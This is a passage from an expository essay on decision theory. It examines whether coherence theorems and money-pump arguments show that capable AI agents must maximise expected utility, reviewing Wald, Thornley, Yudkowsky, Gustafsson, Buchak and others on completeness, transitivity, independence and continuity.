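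These are real penalties for inconsistency, but they fall on beliefs. An agent with faultless probabilities could still have circular preferences between pizzas.

### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first complete class theorems in the 1940s, while studying how to choose between statistical procedures when nobody knows which state of the world is the true one. A small case shows how they work. There are two states and three options, with these payoffs in the first and second state:

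a = (4, 0), b = (0, 4), c = (1, 1)

Let p be the probability of the first state. The expected payoffs are 4p for a, 4(1 − p) for b, and 1 for c. For c to be the best option, p would have to be both at most 1/4 and at least 3/4, which is impossible. Whatever p is, the agent can do better than c by tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b, which gives an expected payoff of 2 in both states.

If c is instead (3, 3), it is the best option for any p between 1/4 and 3/4. No mixture of a and b beats it in both states, because the two payoffs of any such mixture add up to 4, while c's add up to 6.

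For the general proof, we plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the first and second states. The options and their mixtures fill a triangle. If no point of the triangle is better than c in both states, we can draw a straight line through c with the whole triangle on or below it. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. For c = (3, 3), one such line is x + y = 6, which gives each state probability 1/2. At those probabilities, no option has a higher expected payoff than c.

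With finitely many states, and finitely many options that the agent may mix at random, an option is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance. Each condition matters:

- Without random mixing, c = (1, 1) would be undominated, because neither a nor b beats it in both states, and yet no probabilities would make it best.
- If zero probabilities were allowed, some dominated options would count as best. An option worth (4, 1) dominates a, but a ties with it when the first state is certain.
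- With infinitely many options, an undominated option may be best only when some state has zero probability. This happens at the ends of a quarter circle of options. Infinitely many states bring further complications, and statisticians then often have to work with limits of expected-utility rules.

The theorem also covers only one decision problem at a time. An agent that always picks the option with the best worst case takes (1, 1) over (10, 0), which fits a p of at most 0.1, and over (0, 10), which fits a p of at least 0.9. Neither choice is dominated, but no single probability fits both. We find a loss only if we treat the two choices as one problem and add the payoffs. The agent then gets (2, 2) when it could have had (10, 10).

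The most important assumption for the argument about AI is that every possible result can be placed on a single scale. We make this assumption in the notation, when we write a number such as 4 for what an option yields in a state. An agent with a preferential gap between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty has no such scale, so we can't plot its options or draw the line.

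The coin toss also relies on the payoffs being utilities that the agent averages, since otherwise a fair toss between a and b isn't worth 2 in each state. If the payoffs are dollars, and the agent would rather have $1 for certain than an even chance of $4 or nothing, it has no reason to give up c for the toss. The theorem therefore assumes an agent that already maximises expected utility when it knows the odds, and extends this to cases where it doesn't, so it can't show that an agent must have a utility function.

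### Thornley's claim

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the same list and concluded that nothing on it supports the first premise of the coherence argument. By "coherence theorem" he meant a theorem stating that any agent without an expected-utility representation is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and he claimed that no such theorem exists. In the comments he explained that he was denying even a weak version of the premise, that every such agent would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation, so pointing out that the harmful situations might never arise does not answer him.

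Thornley accepts that there are money-pump arguments, including those in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, which gives one for each of the four axioms. He distinguishes these arguments from theorems because they rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and those assumptions may be false. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they lose their support if the argument for completeness fails.

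In his 2007 appendix, Omohundro set out to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley finds that the derivation leaves out two axioms, completeness and continuity. Because Omohundro overlooks completeness, he treats the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity. But an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and has a preferential gap between A and C, has no cycle to exploit even though its preferences aren't transitive. Green (1987), the paper Omohundro says he is simplifying, assumes every axiom except independence.

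Thornley's appendix quotes fourteen texts to show that people in AI safety do make the claim he denies. Some quotations are clear. Omohundro says he has shown that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid vulnerabilities, and Yudkowsky says that anyone whose behaviour doesn't fit the pattern must be visibly harming their own interests. Others are weaker evidence. Arbital's definition of a coherence theorem doesn't mention expected utility. *Money-pumping: the axiomatic approach* states that you are vulnerable only to the extent that you deviate from the VNM axioms. Read strictly, this means that agents who obey the axioms are safe. The coherence argument depends on the converse, that agents who break them are vulnerable. But the post later concludes that other decision theories are bad for your wealth, which does depend on the converse.

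### What to call the theorems

Many of the first replies to *There are no coherence theorems* were about its title. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the title "just straightforwardly wrong". He argued that the cited theorems are real and bear on whether agents are coherent in some sense. He compared the post to an imaginary one entitled "There are no voting impossibility theorems", which would define "voting impossibility theorems" so narrowly that Arrow's theorem didn't count, then accuse everyone who had used the phrase of an error. A commenter on LessWrong preferred a looser definition, in which a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property.

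Thornley replied that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked. On a loose definition such theorems exist, but the first premise of the argument is still false. He gave the same answer to those who preferred Yudkowsky's formula, which says that an agent that avoids harming itself in sense X has coherence property Y. If X is avoiding dominated strategies and Y is having an expected-utility representation, no theorem on the list shows that X implies Y without further assumptions. If X and Y stand for something else, the theorem may be true but won't support the premise.

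This part of the dispute is only about which results to call "coherence theorems". Habryka has a point about the title, since many readers would count von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as one and would be puzzled to hear that there are none. But no prediction about AI depends on the label, and writers can avoid the problem by naming a particular theorem and stating its assumptions.

### Whether the missing assumption matters

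The alignment researcher Rohin Shah also objected. Thornley's appendix quotes a post by Shah, although that post criticises the use of coherence arguments. Shah and Thornley worked out how much they agreed on in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, over three days in February 2023.

Shah began by proving a small theorem. Suppose that for any two possible worlds there is an amount the agent would pay to move from one to the other, where a negative amount means the agent would have to be paid. Suppose also that no round trip costs the agent money overall. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and again from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to go back to world 1. Otherwise the three moves would be a money pump. For example, if it pays $2 for the first move and $3 for the second, it must demand at least $5 for the third.

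This is a theorem, and it does derive a kind of consistency from the absence of money pumps. Shah pointed out that it assumes the agent has a price for every move, which implies completeness, and that these prices don't change over time. Thornley agreed that it was a theorem but said it ruled out only cycles. An agent without cycles may still lack an expected-utility representation.

Shah and Thornley then agreed, on the basis of the complete class theorem, that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies, it must have an expected-utility representation. By the end Shah had dropped the mention of transitivity, and Thornley accepted that version too. Both versions claim more than the theorem proves. An agent that chooses as in the Allais paradox can have complete and transitive preferences and never pick an option that does worse in every state,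 yet it has no expected-utility representation. Their conclusion requires either the utilities that the complete class theorem takes as given or a separate argument that violating independence leads to losses. Neither of them raised this point, and it makes the gap in the coherence argument somewhat wider than their exchange suggests.

The remaining question was whether leaving out "complete and transitive" is a serious mistake. Shah thought it was not. He argued that anyone who puts a theorem into English leaves out some of its assumptions, often because they are part of the notation, and that a good writer keeps the ones the audience might reject. He would have been more sympathetic to advice to mention completeness whenever coherence theorems come up, but he preferred advising people to argue for, or openly assume, the claim that the AI has goals or preferences at all. He also objected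 to Thornley's statement that the error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade, because an earlier post by Shah had argued that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences.

About a year later Thornley answered that the omission matters, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is meant to establish. He is right. Leaving out an assumption does little harm when readers would grant it, but here the question is whether future AI systems will satisfy the VNM axioms, and a writer who leaves out "if its preferences are complete" has assumed one of those axioms without saying so. Shah's complaint about credit is fair, but it concerns who noticed the problem first. Shah and Thornley agree that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous.

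Thornley's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that AI systems trained in the usual way may have expected-utility representations for other reasons, and that systems without them could still be dangerous.

### Yudkowsky's counterexample

Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong that Thornley had failed to distinguish representation theorems from coherence theorems. On its own this isn't much of a disagreement, since Thornley also classes the results of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey as representation theorems, for the same reason. But the distinction does count against Arbital's page, which lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a coherence theorem.

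Yudkowsky then tried to supply what the complete class theorem leaves out. For transitivity, he used the familiar argument in which an agent pays a penny for each trade around a cycle. For completeness, he proposed swapping any two goods the agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction helped complete a money pump. He supposed that an agent with no preference either way would not object. He combined these arguments with the complete class theorem and declared that the result was a coherence theorem and refuted the post.

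Thornley replied that the penny trades rule out cycles but not every failure of transitivity. He also replied that an agent with a preferential gap can object to a swap, because it can follow a policy of never choosing an option that it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. A separate literature on completeness addresses whether this policy protects such an agent. For the claim about theorems, it is enough that Yudkowsky's second step relies on an assumption about behaviour, that agents with gaps will accept any swap. Thornley wrote a year later that nobody had disputed his claim that the first premise is false. Yudkowsky had disputed it, although his argument doesn't work as a proof.

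Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, is not dominated, and can't be viewed as an expected-utility maximiser, and asked what it actually does. He contrasted this with a rock, to which the complete class theorem doesn't apply because a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison, because we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which is a complete set of preferences. He described an agent that prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has a preferential gap between each of these and B. He then showed where the proof of the complete class theorem fails for this agent. Without completeness there are no utilities to plot, so there is no line to separate the options, and therefore no probabilities.

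That shows that the theorem doesn't apply, but it isn't a description of behaviour, and Yudkowsky was entitled to ask for one. Thornley gave one in a later discussion. An agent holding A trades it for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+, a slightly improved B. If its preferences were complete, its willingness to trade in both directions would suggest that it was indifferent between A and B, and it would then take B+. It ends up with A, and nothing it turned down is something it prefers to A, so it has lost nothing by its own standards. (This assumes that its preferences are about A and B rather than about whole sequences of trades.)

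The example shows that an agent can behave in this way without loss, but not that a capable system would. Habryka had asked for a case in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has incomplete preferences without this being obviously foolish, and Thornley answered at the time that he was working on it. One commenter in the LessWrong thread replied that an agent is also dominated if it forgoes free money, even if nobody takes money from it. Two people asked how Thornley's agent would do that, and neither got an answer there. This disagreement is substantive because it concerns how real agents with incomplete preferences would behave and what they would lose.

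### Whether many theorems add up to a strong case

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that people who attack von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are attacking the wrong theorem. In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, which Thornley's appendix quotes, he treats the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem as the main coherence theorems. He doubts whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's should count as one, because it starts with probabilities, while the others derive them from the agent's choices. He summarises the coherence theorems as showing that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or wastes resources.

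He is right that the theorems differ in this way, and the difference matters for critics who know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. But citing a different theorem doesn't establish the premise. Savage's theorem yields probabilities but involves no waste, while the complete class theorem does involve waste but assumes utilities from the start.

Wentworth thinks expected utility is really justified by the many theorems and some empirical results that point in a similar direction, rather than by any single theorem, and that the proper coherence theorem is still to be discovered. Yudkowsky similarly compares the theorems to many spotlights on one mathematical structure, and says that no rival to expected utility has nearly as many.

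How much this adds depends on whether the theorems support the conclusion independently. They don't independently support completeness, because all the theorems about preferences assume it and the theorems about beliefs assume something similar. Ten theorems that share an assumption support it no more than one does. They are better evidence that once an agent ranks everything, several different and fairly natural conditions lead to expected utility.

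Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that Thornley was attacking a weak version of the case. In her version, people in AI safety are already interested in goal-directed systems and need a mathematical framework for studying them. The theorems are moderate evidence that expected utility belongs in that framework, and the theory built on it, such as game theory and learning theory, is further evidence. Thornley accepted most of this but replied that the version he attacked had long been prominent on LessWrong. He added that its failure matters in practice, because researchers who believed it had no reason to consider incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that let people shut them down. Kosoy thought it would be better to debate that proposal directly.

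The two positions are compatible, because a framework can be the best one available for studying goal-directed systems even if nobody has proved that all capable systems must fit it. Kosoy's argument supports using expected utility in theoretical work, but it isn't enough to support the forecast about future AI.

### Theorems nearer to what the argument needs

Some theorems cover agents with incomplete preferences. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences would behave as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before a game and then followed that function throughout. Thornley replied that this roughly matched a published theorem. In results of this type, the agent has a set of utility functions and ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does. Suppose one function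 counts people who learn to read and another counts people who live to sixty. The functions disagree about whether two more readers are better than two more people living to sixty, so the agent has a preferential gap between those outcomes. The agent prefers three more readers to two, because one function ranks three higher and the other ranks them equally. An expected-utility maximiser is the special case with only one function. These are again representation theorems, and they involve no losses.

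Wentworth and David Lorell proved a different kind of result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In their setup, an agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has any value. The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state at each step. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values, in which all final states are equally good.

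Consider a robot that can move from any room of a house to any other in one step, and whose policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there when it could go to the cellar, so the policy is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the cellar. If it starts in the cellar, it stays there too, so the cellar must also be at least as good as the kitchen. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so all the rooms must have equal value. But a policy of always going to the kitchen is optimal for any values that rank the kitchen highest. In general, the theorem excludes exactly those policies whose choices, linked together, imply that every final state is at least as good as every other.

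A common objection to coherence arguments is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The toy theorem shows that this is false if we assume that only the final state counts and that the final states can't all have the same value. The theorem doesn't involve money, trades or an opponent, and in these respects it is closer than Savage's theorem to what the coherence argument requires.

It is still far from the full claim. Because the setting has no chance in it, the values give only an ordering of final states, and the theorem doesn't show how an agent would treat gambles. It also excludes very little. For example, a robot might stay where it is if it starts in the kitchen or the cellar, and go to the kitchen if it starts in the attic. That policy is optimal for values on which the kitchen and the cellar are equally good and the attic is worse. And since each final state gets a number,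 the theorem again assumes completeness. A robot with preferential gaps between all the rooms could stay wherever it started. Its policy would be incoherent by the theorem's standard, even though the robot would never end up in a room that it liked less than one it could have reached.

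## Whether breaking transitivity, independence or continuity costs the agent anything

The claim that an agent loses by breaking the axioms therefore has to rest on separate money pumps for each axiom. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a strict standard, under which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew from the start every offer it would face. Without that knowledge the loss proves little, since a trader who knows more than the agent can take its money however sensible its preferences are.

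You can check a pump against this standard in three steps:

1. Draw the tree of choices, with a branch for each offer the agent could accept or refuse and for each chance event.
2. Write down what the agent knows at the start about later offers and about its own later choices.
3. Begin with the last choice and work back, asking each time whether the agent's preferences force the move that leads to the loss.

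Working back from the end like this is called backward induction.

### Transitivity

The pizza example fails the test. An agent that prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion loses its penny because it judges each offer separately. Suppose it holds a mushroom slice and knows that three offers are coming (pineapple for a penny, then onion for free, then mushroom for free), and that trading stops if it refuses one.

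An agent that looks ahead knows it would accept the third offer, because it prefers mushroom to onion. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with mushroom, while refusing would leave it with pineapple. It prefers pineapple, so it will refuse. The first offer then amounts to pineapple for a penny, and the agent accepts. It ends up with a slice it likes better than the one it had, and it has lost nothing by its own standards.

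A more persistent trader can still exploit the agent. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all, and charges the penny for the last swap, from onion to mushroom. If the agent refused the onion at the second offer, it would accept it at the third and end up with onion anyway. It prefers mushroom less a penny to onion, so it accepts all three offers.

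This pump depends on what the agent expects to do after it has made a mistake. If it thinks that accepting the first offer would be irrational, it may also expect to choose badly afterwards, and that expectation can make refusing the right choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the problem by putting the payment first. In pizza terms, the agent holds a mushroom slice and faces these offers:

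1. Pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses, swap the mushroom slice for onion and receive no more offers.
3. If it refuses again, swap the mushroom slice for pineapple.

The agent would take the pineapple at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and it would take the onion. That makes the first offer a choice between paying a penny for mushroom and ending up with onion, so it pays the penny. It could have kept the same mushroom slice for free by refusing all three offers.

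Each offer the agent would accept ends the trading, so the argument works without any assumption about how the agent behaves after a mistake. If adding a penny to every option leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, a longer version of the pump costs the agent more than a million dollars.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a way out he calls self-regulation, in which the agent avoids any option that could lead to a result it would never have picked from the full list. It would never pick mushroom less a penny while plain mushroom was on the list, so it refuses the first offer. Gustafsson answers that backward induction still shows the refusal to be irrational. Ahmed replies that the agent keeps its penny either way. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question, which is what rationality requires. But it is relevant to forecasts about AI, because a machine that regulated itself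 could keep its circular preferences without losing money.

Preferences can also break transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent within each pair, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. The pizza pump doesn't work here because there is no cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson therefore builds gambles that do form one. A spinner has three sections, each with some chance of coming up, and the entries in the table are lumps of sugar.

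| Gamble | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The first gamble beats the second in section 1, and the drinker is indifferent between them in the other two sections. In the same way, the second beats the third in section 3, and the third beats the first in section 2. If the drinker must prefer a gamble that is better in one section and no worse in the others, their preferences over the gambles are circular, and the payment-first pump applies. This assumption is quite plausible, but the pizza case didn't need it.

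### Independence

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first pair with every chance cut to a quarter, so independence requires the same choice in both. No utilities fit the pattern. If u(0) = 0, the first preference requires

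u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000),

while the second requires 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), which is the same as

0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000).

Suppose an agent with these preferences holds a ticket that pays 3,000 if some event with a 25% chance happens. Before the event is settled, a trader offers, for 1, to change the prize to an 80% chance of 4,000. That gives the agent a 20% chance of 4,000 overall, so it pays. If the event then happens, the trader offers to change the prize back to 3,000 for certain, for another 1, and the agent pays again. It has its original lottery back, less 2 if the event happened and less 1 if it didn't. (The payments have to be too small to reverse either preference.)

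An agent that looks ahead also avoids this. It foresees that it would pay to swap back, so it would gain nothing from the first swap and refuses it.

In Gustafsson's pump, the agent again pays first. This time it starts with the ticket it likes better, which gives it an 80% chance of 4,000 if the 25% event happens. The trader offers to go away for 1. If the agent refuses and the event happens, the trader will offer 3,000 for certain in exchange for the 80% chance, at no charge. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to holding a 25% chance of 3,000. It prefers the 20% chance of 4,000, even after paying 1. So it pays, and whatever happens, it ends up 1 worse off than if it had refused both offers.

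How an agent fares depends on how it chooses over time. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) compares three ways of doing this. A myopic agent picks whatever looks best at each step, ignoring what it will do later. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it expects to carry out. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it.

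| Way of choosing | When the trader offers to swap and swap back | When the trader offers to go away for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays for each swap and loses 1 or 2 | Refuses, then takes the 3,000 if the event happens |
| Sophisticated | Refuses and keeps the 25% chance of 3,000 | Pays 1 to keep its own ticket |
| Resolute | Pays 1 for the 20% chance of 4,000 and keeps it | Refuses both offers and keeps its ticket for free |

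The resolute agent breaks independence and never pays for something it could have had for free. Etchart-Vincent uses a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond to explain how this is possible. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. If it also carries out its original plan, ignores the parts of the decision tree it has already passed, and treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall odds, then it must satisfy independence. Such an agent can break independence only by giving up one of these three habits. The sophisticated agent doesn't carry out its best plan, and the resolute agent considers parts of the tree it has already passed. An agent could instead give up the third habit, so that it need not treat a 25% chance of an 80% chance as a 20% chance.

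### Whether the past may count

The economist Mark Machina argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that risks an agent has already faced should count in its later choices. He thinks the usual argument against breaking independence assumes what it sets out to prove. It cuts off the part of the tree that the agent has passed and treats the agent as if it had started from its current position. But an agent that breaks independence cares about how the branches combine, so cutting some of them off changes what it is choosing between. By the time the trader offers 3,000 for certain, the agent has already come through a 75% risk of getting nothing. It may then prefer to keep the 80% chance of 4,000, although it would take the 3,000 if it faced the same choice without that earlier risk.

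Machina's best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

Gustafsson accepts that the mother is reasonable but denies that she needs the past. What she wants is a fair distribution, and Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. If the outcomes include fairness, her preferences fit expected utility. This is convincing for the mother. It is harder to see what the corresponding difference would be for someone holding a lottery ticket, since 3,000 buys the same things whatever risks came before it. (How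 far one may redescribe outcomes in this way is a question about what the utility function is defined over.)

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice on other grounds. He compares the agent at different times to several people who would all gain by cooperating. If the later self insists on taking the 3,000, the earlier self will pay to prevent it, and both will be worse off than if the later self had kept to the plan. But sticking to a plan can take willpower, and Etchart-Vincent reports that in the few experiments on the subject, people mostly ignored the past and departed from their best plans.

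Gustafsson asks what being resolute would consist of, and objects to each answer:

- The agent might still prefer the 3,000 when the time comes and turn it down anyway. Then it acts against its own preference, all things considered, which he thinks is irrational.
- Adopting the plan might change its preferences. Then it escapes only by dropping the preferences that the pump was aimed at.
- Adopting the plan might make it unable to take the 3,000. Then it had an extra option at the start, to bind itself, which was not in the tree. A trader could make that option expensive.
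- It might care about keeping to plans for their own sake. Gustafsson sees no reason to care, since having decided something in the past is not in itself a reason to do it now.

These are good objections to calling resolute choice rational, although philosophers still dispute them. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that nobody can show an agent's behaviour over time to be irrational if the agent values facing one uncertain prospect rather than another in its own right. But predicting what machines will do is a different question from whether resolute choice is rational. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, as Bales has it, the first objection has little force, because an agent that turns down the 3,000 has no disposition to take it at that point. *Money Pump with Foresight* denies that rationality requires resoluteness but grants that nobody can exploit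 a resolute chooser. A lack of willpower may not stop a machine from being resolute either, if its developers can build it to carry out its plans. The second objection helps the coherence argument most. A machine that replaced its preferences whenever they were about to lead to a loss might end up closer to maximising expected utility, though it could also change them for a single transaction and then change them back.

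### Buchak on risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a rule that breaks independence on purpose. Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability alone. In risk-weighted expected utility the weight also depends on how good the outcome is compared with the other possible results of the same gamble. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes, ordered from worst to best,

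REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* is Rhoda, whose r(p) is p². She values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 0.25 × 100 = 25, because she gives a chance of improvement less weight than its probability.

Rhoda can have the preferences named after Allais. Let her utility be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. A certain $1 million is worth 1 to her. A 10% chance of $5 million with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so she takes the certain million. But she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, worth 0.02, to an 11% chance of $1 million, worth 0.0121. With these utilities an expected-utility maximiser would take the chance of $5 million both times. (Rhoda doesn't show Kahneman and Tversky's pattern, because squaring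 reduces both chances in the second pair by the same factor. Other choices of r produce it.)

Gustafsson has a money pump for these preferences too. A coin toss decides which ticket Rhoda will hold. Heads gives her the 11% chance of $1 million, and tails gives her the mixture with the 1% chance of nothing. After the toss, the trader will offer to swap her ticket for one she prefers, at a price of $2. She would get the 10% chance of $5 million after heads and the certain million after tails, and she would pay in either case. But before the toss, her overall odds are the same with or without the swaps. She has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. So when the trader offers before the toss to go away for $1, she pays $1 to avoid paying $2. She could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

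One reply, which Gustafsson attributes to Buchak among others, is that Rhoda never had the option of refusing every offer. At the start she can't control what she will do after the toss, so paying $1 is her best option. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible at that point, but he criticizes her preferences, which are the only thing stopping her from refusing later. That seems right if the question is whether her preferences cost her anything, because someone with expected-utility preferences would have kept the dollar.

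Buchak holds that both sophisticated and resolute choice can vindicate people like Rhoda, while the philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that sophisticated choice can't. Briggs also points to a problem that arises even without a trader to exploit Rhoda. The value of one part of a gamble, for Rhoda, depends on the other parts, so she can't always value each part separately and then combine the results. Buchak thinks Rhoda can still simplify her problems in natural ways but accepts that the theory has drawbacks. For a machine that makes many decisions on limited computing power, this problem could matter more than a hypothetical money pump.

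Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, argues that Rhoda's estimates are less accurate than they could be. She values a bet that pays 100 on heads at 25, and a bet that pays 100 on tails at 25 as well. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so her squared errors total 75² + 25² = 6,250 however the coin lands. Someone who valued both at 50 would total 5,000. Buchak replies that this shows only that another set of estimates is closer to the truth. It doesn't show that Rhoda will choose an option that does worse than another in every case, which the first step of the coherence argument requires.

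### Agents that choose a whole policy

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, makes a case against independence that applies to AI in particular. In Yudkowsky's argument for independence, the agent sees how a chance event turned out and then stops caring about how else it could have gone. Once the coin has fallen, the agent treats its remaining 90% chance of $5 million as if there had never been any other possibility. Garrabrant thinks an agent that approved of its own way of choosing would not do this.

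The standard example is known as counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $50. On heads it gives you $1 million, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975.

After tails, an agent gains nothing by paying. If it reconsiders at this point, it will keep its $50, so before the toss it would have wanted to turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent doesn't need to change itself, because it chooses at the outset what to do after every possible observation and still takes the other branches into account when it learns which one it is in.

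The pumps for independence don't work on such an agent. In Kahneman and Tversky's case, it ranks the 20% chance of 4,000 first among the available policies and turns down the 3,000 when the trader offers it. It needs to rank lotteries to pick a favourite, but the ranking doesn't have to satisfy independence. A ranking with cycles could still leave it with no favourite, so Garrabrant's case doesn't remove the reason to satisfy transitivity.

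Supporters of updateless decision theory usually state it in terms of expected utility, which Garrabrant regards as an assumption left over from the older view. One objection is that his view has no account of coherence, because an agent that makes a single choice of policy has no other choices for it to be consistent with. He doesn't claim to have a finished theory. He also thinks AI systems probably won't be updateless when humans lose control of them, though machines that understand themselves and can rewrite themselves might soon become updateless.

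That last point is awkward for Omohundro's version of the coherence argument, which relies on self-modification. If machines rewrite themselves to avoid regrettable choices, they could make themselves updateless for the same reason, which would remove the usual grounds for expecting them to satisfy independence. Garrabrant hasn't shown that such machines would break independence. Bales notes Garrabrant's suggestion that the argument for expected utility fails for updateless agents, but sets the debate aside.

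### Continuity

Suppose an agent prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death to get the second bar. This agent breaks continuity, which requires it to take the gamble if the risk of death is small enough.

Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for preferences like these. The nearest thing is what he calls quasi-exploitability:

1. The agent prefers two bars to one by some margin, so it also prefers two bars less a penny to one bar.
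2. It prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death.
3. By transitivity, it prefers two bars less a penny to any such gamble.

An agent that holds the gamble will therefore pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death, and the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. The agent isn't guaranteed a loss, however foolish this may look, because there is always some chance that the payment saves its life.

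Gustafsson describes his argument for continuity as only almost a money pump. It also requires the principle that a rational agent never pays a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference. He concedes that this principle is less certain than the rule against paying for what you could keep for free, and that an agent for whom death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar might reasonably break it. He also mentions a rule that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but breaks continuity, and an agent who follows it can't be pumped for a sure loss. The rule ranks lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome, and by their chances of the next worst only if the first chances are equal.

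Bales doubts that advanced AI must also avoid quasi-exploitation, a claim that might repair the coherence argument. Developers might even want a machine that gives absolute priority to avoiding some harms, and this would not expose it to a sure loss of money. Still, this offers little comfort to anyone worried about single-minded machines, because the candy-bar agent still maximises something, with survival first and candy second.

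### What each pump assumes

| Target | Guaranteed loss? | Needs completeness? | Other conditions on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles of strict preference | Yes | No | None beyond those shared by all the pumps |
| Every failure of transitivity | Yes | Yes | A gamble that is better in one event and no worse in the others is preferred |
| Kahneman and Tversky's reversal | Yes | No | None beyond those shared by all the pumps |
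| Allais preferences | Yes | No | The same odds with a payment taken off every prize are worse |
| Every failure of independence | Yes | Yes | Transitivity, and making one prize worse makes the lottery worse |
| Failures of continuity | No | Yes | Transitivity and independence |

All the money pumps assume that an agent who strictly prefers one option to another would pay some small enough amount to get it. Bales notes that a finite machine may not have preferences fine-grained enough for this to hold. For cases where money has a smallest unit, Gustafsson proposes charging that unit with some probability, but then the agent is no longer certain to lose money.

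Money pump arguments also assume that only the part of the decision tree still ahead affects which option the agent should take. An online question titled *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that their assumptions are very restrictive. The arguments allow the agent to remember everything and require only that its memories make no difference to what it should choose. Resolute and updateless agents don't meet that requirement.

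Some critics say that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems to exploit even an expected-utility maximiser. Each offer adds a little money, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a little more. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept them all, since it would see at the first offer that it would end up poorer. Bales considers only finite series, which is reasonable for machines.

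Gustafsson counts preferences as irrational if they would lead to a loss in some imaginable series of trades (a money pump), even if the agent never faces those trades. But whether training or competition would remove such preferences from a machine depends on whether it faces similar trades.

The rows of the table differ most in whether they need completeness. The money pumps against cycles and outright reversals work even on an agent that can't compare every pair of options, because each step follows from a strict preference the agent already has. The theorem also requires ruling out an agent that prefers A to B but has a preferential gap between them once each is mixed with the same chance of C, and Gustafsson relies on completeness to do this.

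## Whether an agent must be able to rank every pair of options

Gustafsson's general arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so it matters a lot whether an agent with preferential gaps has to lose anything. Economists have doubted since at least the 1960s that people's preferences are complete, or that they need to be.

### Telling a gap from indifference

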